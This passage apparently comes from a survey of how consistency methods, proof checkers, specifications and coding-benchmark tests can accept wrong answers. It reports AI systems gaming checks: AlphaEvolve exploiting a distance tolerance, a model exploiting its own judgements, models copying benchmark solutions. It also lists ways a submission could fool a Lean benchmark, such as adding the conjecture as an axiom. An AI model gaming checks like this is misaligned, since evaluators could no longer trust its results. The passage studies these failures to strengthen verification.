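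With N problems, each one gets only 1/N of the training, so its own parameter changes slowly, while every problem updates the shared parameter. If no answer is clearly ahead on most problems, a small common bias changes many votes, and those votes then strengthen the bias. Once one answer is well ahead on a problem, a small shift has little effect on the vote. The result therefore depends on whether the model settles each problem separately before it drifts towards one answer for all of them. Adding problems slows the separate settling but not the drift.

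For votes among three answers, the number of problems at which collapse begins is roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F]),

where λ is the strength of the shared parameter's influence and δ is the size of the initial common bias. F is the average push towards the majority answer, given by p(1 − p)(2p − 1) when the model prefers one answer with probability p. F* is the largest value this push can take, about 0.096.

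Suppose λ is 0.1 and δ is 0.01. If the model starts by giving its preferred answers 60% probability, collapse begins at about 660 problems. At 75%, it begins at about 17,700, and above 79%, a small common bias always shrinks. The theoretical model also explains why models that start out confident are more stable, whether or not they are right.

Ding tested the mechanism in a small language-model-style network. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. A bonus for using a variety of answers stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but the network's answers then followed another shared pattern unrelated to the task. Accuracy still fell, so excluding one trivial solution isn't enough to make the constraints complete.

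The two October papers are compatible. Wilson and colleagues found little shared error in the updates they measured, while Ding shows how even a small shared component can grow over a long training run. In both, the danger comes from errors common to many problems, which consistency within a single model doesn't reveal.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (ICML 2026) tested ten leading models on 491 concepts, checking whether each model applied a concept in the same way when it produced an answer and when it later judged that answer. The more consistent models were more vulnerable to a set of clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This correlation across ten models doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it is a reason not to treat a model's approval of its own answer as independent evidence.

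### Models stronger than their supervisors

One probe with a low CCS loss that separates "Banana" from "Shed" is enough to show that the CCS constraints are partial. Successes are harder to generalise, because they depend on the learner's inductive bias as well as the constraints. CCS recovered the sentiment of film reviews with one prompt and Alice's opinion with another, and the user couldn't tell from a low loss which it had recovered.

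The researchers could tell because they had labels. Some of the methods also used labels in less obvious ways, such as to choose which CCS output means "true" or to decide when to stop revising answers. He and colleagues propose measuring how long a model can train on its own votes before it collapses. This test requires labels because they define collapse by comparing the model's rewards with the true rewards, although they describe the test as label-free.

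Another problem arises when a model has information its supervisors lack. Suppose its activations represent both whether a claim is true and whether a well-informed person would believe it. Both features could satisfy the same consistency rules, and they agree on every question that people can label correctly, so those labels can't show which feature a method has found. A method could score 100% on those questions and still predict what people would believe, rather than what is true, on the harder ones, where the model's extra information would matter.

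Experiments can partly address this by using recorded answers that the human supervisors can't work out, as in the blog-post task from the first section. The writers had stated their own gender, so Wen and colleagues could check judgements that human annotators found hard. ICM clearly outperformed the annotators, which is evidence that it did more than reproduce human guesses. But this result covers only one concept, which the pretrained model already represented well, and it can't show which feature the method would find on a question with no recorded answer.

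Without such answers, a supervisor can still add random words or a fictional person's opinion to the questions and check whether the method's output follows the addition. This works however capable the model is, because the supervisor knows what was added. A method that fails the test is unreliable, but one that passes may still follow some other feature that the supervisor didn't think to vary.

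Another option is to reward a model for passing a check on the answer itself. He and colleagues tried this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Having the model judge its own solutions worked much better than rewarding confidence. Around step 200 the judgements became less accurate as the model learned to exploit them, although they later recovered. An ordinary program could check the solutions without becoming less reliable as the model improves. It would have to check which numbers the solution uses as well as the result, since otherwise the model could just write down the target.

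## Observed cases: machine-checked proofs and formal specifications

A *proof checker* takes a mathematical theorem and a proposed proof, both in a formal language, and tests whether every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. Mathematicians increasingly use proof checkers on the output of AI systems, because a proof that passes is valid however the system found it.

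### What a proof checker certifies

Most of the cases below use the proof checker Lean. Other software can help build a Lean proof, but a small central program, the *kernel*, checks the finished proof. This check is complete for the question of whether the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement does follow, unless the kernel has a fault.

A dishonest or careless submission can still pass or bypass the kernel's checks without proving the intended statement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI systems must prove or disprove 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. A submission could prove a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, add the conjecture as an axiom, or switch off the kernel's checks. The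 benchmark therefore uses a program called Comparator, which requires the statement and all the definitions behind it to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. Users then need to trust only the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which Comparator runs.

None of this tests whether the trusted copy expresses the intended claim. Lean's conventions can mislead a reader who knows only ordinary mathematics. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and the formula a − b + b = a is false when a is 2 and b is 3. Dividing by zero gives zero. Assumptions can also contradict each other without anyone noticing. For example, a theorem about all natural numbers below zero is true whatever its conclusion, and the kernel will accept a proof of it.

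Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim. The difficulty of that comparison varies enormously from one problem to another.

### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The conjecture concerns *polynomial maps*, which turn a list of n complex numbers into another such list using only addition and multiplication. The map's *Jacobian determinant*, calculated from its derivatives, is non-zero at a point if the map can be reversed near that point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the original everywhere.

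Terence Tao gave the counterexample on the blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It turns three numbers x, y and z into three others:

a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Refuting the conjecture in three dimensions takes two calculations. One is the determinant of the 3 × 3 grid formed by the derivatives of the three formulas with respect to x, y and z. All terms containing x, y or z must cancel, and they do, leaving −2. The case x = 0 is easy to check by hand, because the derivatives of c are then 2, 0 and 0, and the determinant is −2 for any y and z. Other values of x need the full expansion, which a computer algebra program does immediately.

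The other calculation shows that two different points have the same image. At (0, 0, −1/4), a is −1/4 and both b and c are 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

a = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

b = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

c = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to both points, which is impossible. (The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) has the same image too, but two points are enough.)

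Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The determinant of a general map of degree 7 in three variables can have degree 18. In that case 1,329 coefficients must vanish and the map has only 360 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search looked hopeless. (The post on What's new gives these figures as 1,299 and 120, but the first is an error and the second counts the coefficients of only one of the map's three polynomials.)

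Tao later worked out a more natural description of the counterexample, though confirming that the conjecture is false doesn't require it. The description uses the map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to give a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any one of them can be the linear polynomial, with the other two forming the quadratic. Once the scale of the factors is fixed, three different pairs therefore give the same cubic. The pairs are well separated, so a small adjustment never turns one into another, and the map is reversible locally but not globally. The counterexample is a slice of this map whose inputs happen to correspond to ordinary three-dimensional space, a coincidence for which Tao has no fully satisfying geometric explanation.

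Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, repeated the two calculations in Isabelle/HOL, another proof checker. Their formal statement needs a few pages of definitions, of a polynomial, its derivatives, the determinant and an inverse, which anyone can compare with a textbook. The researchers also proved that their rules for derivatives agree with the usual ones for complex functions.

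Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged produces a counterexample in every dimension above three, but this does not help in two dimensions, where the conjecture remains open. The check can disprove the conjecture but could never have proved it, however many candidate counterexamples failed.

### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a statement of Erdős problem 124 in Lean. The problem concerns a set of whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The set 3, 4, 7 qualifies, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of these numbers, with each power of each number used at most once. For example, 20 = 9 + 7 + 4.

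The answer depends on which powers are allowed. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* gives two formal versions of the problem. Aristotle proved the version that allows all powers, including d⁰ = 1. The other version excludes powers below dᵏ for some k of at least 1, and requires that the starting numbers have no common factor. This requirement is necessary because the numbers 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 meet the condition on fractions, but without d⁰ their powers add up only to multiples of 3.

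Including the 1s makes the problem easy. Take any power t on the list. For each starting number d, let dᵐ be its first power that is at least t. The smaller powers of d add up to

1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1),

which is at least (t − 1)/(d − 1). Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, all the smaller powers together add up to at least t − 1. Now add the powers to the collection one at a time, from the smallest up. If the powers so far can make every total from 0 to s, and s is at least t − 1, then including t makes every total up to s + t. No gap ever opens, so every positive integer can be made.

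Without the 1s, the sum of the smaller powers can fall short by 1 for each starting number. This shortfall breaks the argument, so the harder version needs a different idea.

Nguyễn (2025) posted about the proof on the Lean community's forum in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the formal statement. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in two 1997 problem collections. But a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had asked the harder version, which the proof did not appear to address. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 and written it down wrong.

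Lean checked the proof correctly, and the formal statement matched a question Erdős had published. The proof fully answers the 1997 question but leaves the 1996 question open. No proof checker could have detected this difference, because it is between the questions as stated in two papers.

Similar trouble has arisen with other Erdős problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728 in January 2026, and that Aristotle then certified the proof. Tao noted that the problem's original wording had allowed unwanted "trivial" solutions. A few days earlier, Barreto had announced an AI solution to problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Checking the proof in Lean would not have revealed this, because a proof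 can be valid even if the theorem is already known.

One larger trial gives a rough idea of how often proving a formal statement settles the original problem. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it resolved nine of the statements. The announcement quoted in Quanta Magazine counted these as nine open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements came from seven problems, and that the agent had clearly resolved four of those problems. It had settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138.

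The answer to Problem 741 depended on the definition of "density", which measures the share of whole numbers up to some limit that belong to a set. This share may not approach a single value as the limit grows, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density. The agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version for lower density is still open.

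All nine proofs were valid, but they clearly settled only four of the seven problems. Seven problems are too few to give a reliable rate. Not all the gaps were translation mistakes, because the collection deliberately included variants and separate parts of problems.

### Checkable objects and formal statements

Two other benchmarks, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, test AI systems on open problems where the answer is an object instead of a proof. The object, such as a graph, a polynomial or an algorithm, is hard to find but easy to check. The Jacobian counterexample is one such object. Adamczewski and Bloom argue that this format excludes most of mathematics, because most open problems require a proof of a general statement.

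Checks on objects can also be partial. HorizonMath accepts a proposed formula for a constant if the formula agrees with the constant's known value to many digits, but different numbers can also agree to many digits. For example, e raised to the power π√163 isn't a whole number but is within a trillionth of 262,537,412,640,768,744, so a comparison to 25 digits would treat the two as equal. HorizonMath therefore regards accepted formulas as conjectures until someone proves them. It also needs a language model to reject answers that merely write out the known digits.

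FrontierMath: Open Problems has a separate checking program for each problem. In July 2026 its organisers removed two problems because their programs were not reliable enough at recognising correct solutions, which would make those checks over-strict. The organisers also estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so no answer to those problems could pass.

A conjecture written in Lean avoids several of these difficulties. A system can prove either the conjecture or its negation, and an accepted submission is a proof rather than strong numerical evidence. However, Lean's mathematical library must contain the definitions the conjecture needs, and a system with a correct argument may fail to formalise it. If neither the conjecture nor its negation follows from Lean's axioms, no submission can succeed.

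People still have to judge whether a formal statement matches the original problem. Of the statements for the 68 conjectures, 50 came from Google DeepMind's public library. An automated system wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of them. Where Erdős's wording allowed several questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured the spirit of the problem. In the first test, with a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures and four other models resolved none. People and AI systems had solved 17 by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

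### How an AI system exploited numerical scores

In 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner described using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs to raise a score. AlphaEvolve was very good at finding faults in the scoring code.

One of their problems, also among the 68 conjectures, is Erdős's question of whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. The researchers' first scoring program treated distances as equal if they differed by less than a tiny tolerance, so AlphaEvolve placed several vertices almost on top of each other.

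A hexagon illustrates why this works. Cutting a tiny piece off each corner of an equilateral triangle leaves a convex hexagon with two vertices near each original corner. Every vertex is almost exactly the triangle's side length away from the four vertices near the other two corners. If the pieces are small enough, the differences fall below any fixed tolerance, so the hexagon passes even though its distances are not equal and it has no bearing on Erdős's question.

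The remedy was to use exact arithmetic or to assume the worst case for every rounding error. The researchers took the second approach with the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. A scorer that checks the shape's position only at certain moments would miss it passing through a wall in between. The researchers' scorer counted only the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. With this scorer, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known sofa rather than producing a shape that could not make the turn.

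### Specifications that are too loose or too strict

For software, the formal statement is the specification. It usually consists of a *precondition*, which describes the inputs a program must handle, and a *postcondition*, which describes acceptable outputs. A program meets the specification if every input that satisfies the precondition produces an output that satisfies the postcondition.

Preconditions and postconditions can each be too loose or too strict, with opposite consequences. The table gives an example of each fault from Agarwal and colleagues, using the earlier task of finding the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list.

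| Fault | Example | Effect on programs |
|---|---|---|
| precondition too strict | each number must be larger than the one before | a program can give any output for 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and pass (partial) |
| precondition too loose | only the length of the list matters | a correct program may fail on unsorted lists (over-strict) |
| postcondition too loose | any position of the number will do | a program that returns the wrong position passes (partial) |
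| postcondition too strict | the output must be a position in the list | a program that correctly returns −1 fails (over-strict) |

The second row is perhaps the least obvious. Suppose a standard binary search looks for 3 in the unsorted list 3, 2, 3. The middle item is 2, which is less than 3, so the program searches only to the right and returns position 2 instead of position 0. The program is correct for every input it was meant to handle, but it can't meet this specification.

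Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark tests for all four faults on 581 tasks from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The tests come from the site's official collection and from "hacks", inputs that contestants write to break each other's programs. If Codeforces ruled a hack invalid, the precondition should reject it. If a valid hack made a program fail, the postcondition should reject the program's output. Each task has an average of 234 tests, of which 76 check that the specification rejects something.

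Newer models have since replaced the three in the table. The last column excludes the tests for rejection, so it counts specifications that accept everything they should, even if they also accept things they should reject.

| Model | Passed all tests | Passed the tests for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |

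Among GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications that accepted everything they should, about a quarter also accepted an invalid input or a wrong output. The setup may have encouraged this, because the three sample tests the models could run while working were all examples that a specification should accept. Three open-weight models passed all tests on only 21.5% to 25.5% of tasks, but many of their specifications didn't compile, so their scores are weaker evidence of whether the conditions were too loose or too strict.

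A model that can write a correct program may still fail to specify it correctly. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a correct Python program for 153 of 187 tasks for which it had written a faulty specification. Each of these tasks had a single correct output per input. The model also approved 49 of its own specifications when it judged the 191 that tests had shown to be wrong.

Even the full set of tests is only a sample. Measured success fell as the researchers added tests, though by less each time, so some specifications that passed probably still have faults. Passing every test is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that a specification is faithful.

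### A specification that covers no inputs

VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of 189 tasks in Lean, tests the postcondition for each task on correct outputs that it should accept and wrong outputs that it should reject. A specification passes if its postcondition gets all of them right. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a specification that passed this test, but its precondition accepted none of the required inputs.

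A specification whose precondition rejects every required input is useless, because a program can return nonsense for all of those inputs and still have a valid proof of correctness. The networks in the previous section avoided the rule about upside-down 6s in a similar way. Nair and colleagues wrote this specification on purpose, so it shows that output tests can miss the fault, but not how often AI systems make it. To catch the fault, they separately score the share of required inputs that the precondition accepts.

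CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, compares each specification with a hidden reference. This works only if the reference is correct, and Nair and colleagues print one that is wrong. It should require the output to be the area of a triangle, but because of a misplaced condition, it constrains the output only when the base is zero. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, the reference accepts an area of 999, so a system that wrote the correct formula would not match it.

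A second reference in the same paper has a fault that the researchers overlooked. It should require a program to add two integers, x and y. As printed, it requires only that some number r exist such that, if the program's output equals r, then r − x − y = 0. Every program satisfies this requirement. For example, if a program returns 999 for 2 + 3, choosing r = 0 makes the "if" part false, so the requirement holds. Replacing "if … then" with "and" would fix the fault, but Nair and colleagues treat the printed version as equivalent to correct addition. Both faulty references are well-formed, so Lean reports no error for either.

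The software that runs the tests can fail as well. Nair and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol attempt the VERINA tasks in four different setups, for a total of 756 attempts. The records show 185 passes and 469 failures, with no result for the rest. But 357 of the failures came with explicit errors in the testing software. One specification stated its task exactly, requiring a sorted list without duplicates, but passed none of its 20 tests because Lean couldn't find a way to evaluate its general conditions on particular lists. The pass rate is therefore a poor measure of how many specifications were faithful.

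### Proved properties that leave the results open

Most software has no full specification, so people often prove a narrower property. For example, they might prove that a program cannot crash with a memory error, such as reading past the end of a list, on any input up to a set size.

Within those limits the proof covers every input, which ordinary testing could not do. The check is therefore complete for the question of whether the program can crash with a memory error on an input of this size. Such a proof is useful because attackers often exploit memory errors.

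Memory safety rules out many programs, but it doesn't restrict which outputs a program can give for its inputs. A function that should find a number in a list could return −1 every time without looking at the list, and it would never make a memory error. Whatever outputs a program produces, right or wrong, some other program can produce the same outputs without memory errors. Someone who needs the right outputs has to add a postcondition that describes them, or rely on tests.

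## Audits of tests: how much wrong code passes

Programmers check most software by running tests. Each test runs the program on an input and compares the result with the expected one. A test suite is therefore a set of constraints, and its feasible set contains every program that passes. That set includes wrong programs unless something else limits what the program could be, as in the earlier example of low-degree polynomials.

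Several audits have measured how often AI systems submit these wrong programs, but their results apply only to the code they sampled. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 studies but gave no overall error rate, because the studies used code from different sources and judged it differently.

### How a coding benchmark grades a patch

The best-known benchmark of this kind, SWE-bench, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an *issue*, a report of a fault or a request for a change, which the project's developers have since resolved. An AI system gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the system hasn't seen. Some fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix. Others pass both before and after the fix,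 and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch that passes all the tests counts as correct.

Two later benchmarks work the same way. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human experts judged to be fair, and SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks in several programming languages. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* explains that a code change can become a task only if its new tests fail on the old version and pass on the new one. This rule guarantees that the tests distinguish the old code from the accepted fix, but not that they reject code that is wrong in some other way.

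SWE-bench Verified also leaves out existing tests when grading patches, because it runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all the developers' tests on 877 passing patches from three AI tools, and 68 of them (7.8%) broke something that the other files tested.

The feasible set can contain far more wrong patches than correct ones. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Long and Rinard of two older repair tools, SPR and Prophet, which could generate orders of magnitude more wrong patches that passed the tests than correct patches. Language models are much more likely to submit a correct patch, because they read the issue and imitate code that people have written. The share of passing patches that are wrong therefore depends on the system as well as the tests.

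### Mutation scores

*Mutation testing*, which dates from the 1970s, checks tests by running them on slightly altered versions of a correct program. A tool makes the changes, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and each altered version is called a *mutant*. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails on it, and the *mutation score* is the share of mutants they kill.

Suppose a shop prices everything in whole pounds and delivers free on orders of at least £50. One test checks that a £20 order pays for delivery, and another that an £80 order doesn't. The tool replaces the rule with four others:

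| Mutant's rule for free delivery | £20 order | £80 order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than £50 | pays | free | survives |
| at most £50 | free | pays | killed |
| exactly £50 | pays | pays | killed |
| every order | free | free | killed |

The mutation score is 75%. Adding a test that a £50 order is free kills the remaining mutant and raises the score to 100%, but the tests are still partial because any whole-pound minimum from £21 to £50 passes all three. Of those 30 minimums, 29 are wrong, and the tool generated no mutants that use them.

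Adding a test that a £49 order is charged for delivery eliminates all 29. The tests are then complete if we know the program uses a single minimum for free delivery, but partial if it might also, for example, charge for delivery on orders above £1,000.

A surviving mutant can also be harmless. The rule "more than £49" gives the same result as "at least £50" for every order in whole pounds, so no valid test can tell them apart. Someone has to identify such equivalent mutants, because no program can decide in every case whether two programs always behave alike.

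A perfect mutation score shows only that the tests reject the wrong programs someone generated. The score is a good estimate of how much wrong code the tests still allow only if the mutants resemble programmers' actual mistakes. A mutant made by changing one symbol bears little resemblance to the code a language model writes when it misunderstands a request.

### Stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified

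Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used a language model to write both the mutants and the tests that kill them. For each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, their system works as follows:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the accepted fix and the original tests, and writes more tests, including some with unusual inputs.
2. It looks for new tests that depend on incidental details of the accepted fix, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.
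3. A program finds the nearby lines of code that affect the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 writes tests for any of these lines that the tests so far don't run.
4. GPT-5 writes up to two mutants, which should be wrong but pass the original tests.
5. Language models vote, three to a mutant, on whether it concerns the issue and whether it behaves like the accepted fix.
6. If a mutant that behaves differently passes the tests, GPT-5 adds a test that the mutant fails and the accepted fix passes. If a mutant that behaves the same fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

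One task requires a case-insensitive reader for data files that mark missing values with "NO". GPT-5 wrote a mutant that recognises "NO" and "no" but not "No". The mutant passed the original tests, which used only the first two spellings. In another case, GPT-5's stated plan was to introduce an error, but it only removed a comment, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. The vote in step 5 is meant to catch such cases.

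In another task, Django, a framework for building websites, had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program can give to another. The Python function for starting the other program, subprocess.run, accepts only text in these variables, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. The original test tries only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 submitted patches passed without doing the conversion. All 25 failed when SWE-ABS added a test with a number as the password.

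Those patches are wrong only if a password may be a number. Yu and colleagues' summary of the task doesn't mention numeric passwords. The main evidence that they matter is that the accepted fix handles them.

Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on patches from the 30 highest-scoring systems at the end of 2025. Of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new ones. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The average score fell by 14.56 percentage points.

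The rejected patches belonged to 251 tasks. Since up to 30 systems had attempted each task, one missing test could let many wrong patches pass, as the password example shows. A few more or fewer gaps in the tests could therefore noticeably change the 19.78% figure, which covers patches by leading systems on one set of tasks.

The extra tests from the first two steps rejected patches on 190 tasks. Covering lines that no test had run raised this to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251. Mutants probably helped more because a test can run a line of code without checking that its result is right.

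Some of the new tests were over-strict. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display certain values. The accepted fix happened to shorten displayed values to 42 characters, and a new test required every patch to do so, although the issue set no limit. The researchers found tests like this in 53 of the 500 tasks (10.6%) and corrected them by hand. Leaving those tasks out reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. The paper doesn't report what share of correct patches the tests rejected.

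On 100 mutants, the models' votes agreed 98% of the time with human judgements of whether a mutant behaved like the accepted fix. But a patch can behave differently from that fix and still meet every requirement in the issue.

The researchers also tried the method on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, each passed by at least one system. The new tests rejected patches on 97 of them. Systems scored much lower on this benchmark, so hard tasks don't necessarily have strong tests.

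### Why two counts of weak tasks differ

A year earlier, *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found weak tests in only 26 of the 500 tasks. Its system used an older model, GPT-4o, to write new tests and flagged any patch that behaved differently from the accepted fix. Two researchers then reviewed the flagged cases. One task required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test removed both coordinates of a point, while the new test removed only one, causing a patch from one of the systems to stop with an error.

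Of the 584 patches that had passed on those 26 tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. This figure can't be compared with the 19.78% from SWE-ABS, because it leaves out patches for the other 474 tasks.

The SWE-ABS paper credits UTBoost with finding weaknesses in 10 tasks, not 26. Both papers count a task as weak if the new tests reject at least one patch that had passed the original tests, so the count depends on the patches as well as the tests. UTBoost used patches from 45 systems on the December 2024 leaderboard, while SWE-ABS used the top 30 from a year later. Neither paper explains the difference, but the later systems had probably stopped making some of the mistakes that UTBoost's tests catch. If so, the original tests for the other 16 tasks were just as weak but had fewer wrong patches to let through.

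UTBoost also found a fault in the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs. The program had recorded some tests incorrectly in 271 of the 500 tasks, and 79 wrong patches had passed as a result. Wu and colleagues describe a case from an older benchmark in which a patched version of the PHP interpreter helped run the tests used to evaluate it.

### Tests that reject correct patches

An audit that starts from passing patches can find only tests that are too loose. OpenAI started from failures instead. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the company's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description:

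- 35.5% had tests that required particular details of implementation;
- 18.8% had tests for functions that the description didn't ask for;
- 5.1% had other problems.

In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails immediately. In another, the developers had fixed three faults at once. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

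The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI reviewed, not to the whole benchmark. Tasks with over-strict tests were more likely to be among the 138, because such tests make a task hard to pass. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the full 500, but OpenAI didn't review the other 362. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports another audit of SWE-bench Verified, by Wang, Xu and He, which found a mismatch between the issue and the developers' change in 13.6% of tasks.

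Over-strict tests can also favor a system that has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named edit_only, which the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had seen the parameter in a later version of Django.

In July 2026 OpenAI published a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and only these received a full review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all 731), while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI therefore estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, though the unflagged tasks could contain more. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which found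 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or over-strict tests.

OpenAI's reviewers found few loose tests. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. SWE-ABS had rejected passing patches on 65% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it tried. The samples and definitions differ, and some of those rejections may be mistaken. Still, part of the gap is probably because a missing test is harder to notice when reading the existing tests than when a wrong patch has just passed them.

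Passing the tests can mislead even when the patch is correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories. The tests are right to accept copied code that works, but they can't establish whether the model could have solved the task itself, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

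### Loose and strict errors in the same tests

Adding a test can remove wrong patches, correct ones or both from the feasible set, but it can't add any. Small errors in the tests can therefore accumulate. If each of 20 new tests wrongly rejects a random 2% of correct patches, only about 67% of correct patches pass all 20.

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error together. AI agents wrote tests for 619 tasks, most from SWE-Bench Pro, and the researchers ran those tests on 27,749 correct patches and 54,830 wrong ones. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks for which an agent's tests failed on the old code, passed with the accepted fix, and classified every other patch correctly.

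| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks without any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests were the best at rejecting wrong patches, but they rejected every wrong patch on only 48% of tasks. Tasks had an average of 89 wrong patches each, so a suite can reject nearly all of them and still let one through. Sol's tests also accepted only half of the correct patches.

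The tasks behind these figures are fairly difficult, because the researchers left out those where their test-writing systems consistently reproduced the fault. The researchers also counted a test run without a usable result as an error, so some correct patches were not accepted even though they failed no test.

A patch counts as "correct" here if it passes the benchmark's official tests. Lu and colleagues removed tasks whose official tests seemed weak or tied to one implementation, but some disagreements with the remaining tests are hard to judge. One task was to make the web server Caddy accept several network addresses in a single setting. The official tests checked the order of the addresses, while GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored it. The model's test also required an error message if the setting was empty, which the official tests did not. The issue doesn't specify either behavior, so it doesn't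 establish which tests were right.

### Behaviour that the issue leaves open

This kind of gap limits what stronger tests can achieve. After running all the developers' tests, Wang and colleagues had a language model search for inputs on which a passing patch and the accepted fix behave differently. It found such differences for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. The researchers then examined 77 of these by hand, using the issue, the code and the test results. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify which behaviour was correct.

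One undecided patch concerns matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. Saving a chart to a file caused an error because its canvas couldn't be saved. The patch discards the canvas, so it is missing when the chart is loaded again. With the accepted fix, the canvas is still available after loading. Both changes meet the only requirement in the issue, which is to remove the error.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong, counting only those that were certainly wrong. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. The true figure could be even higher if the search missed some differences.

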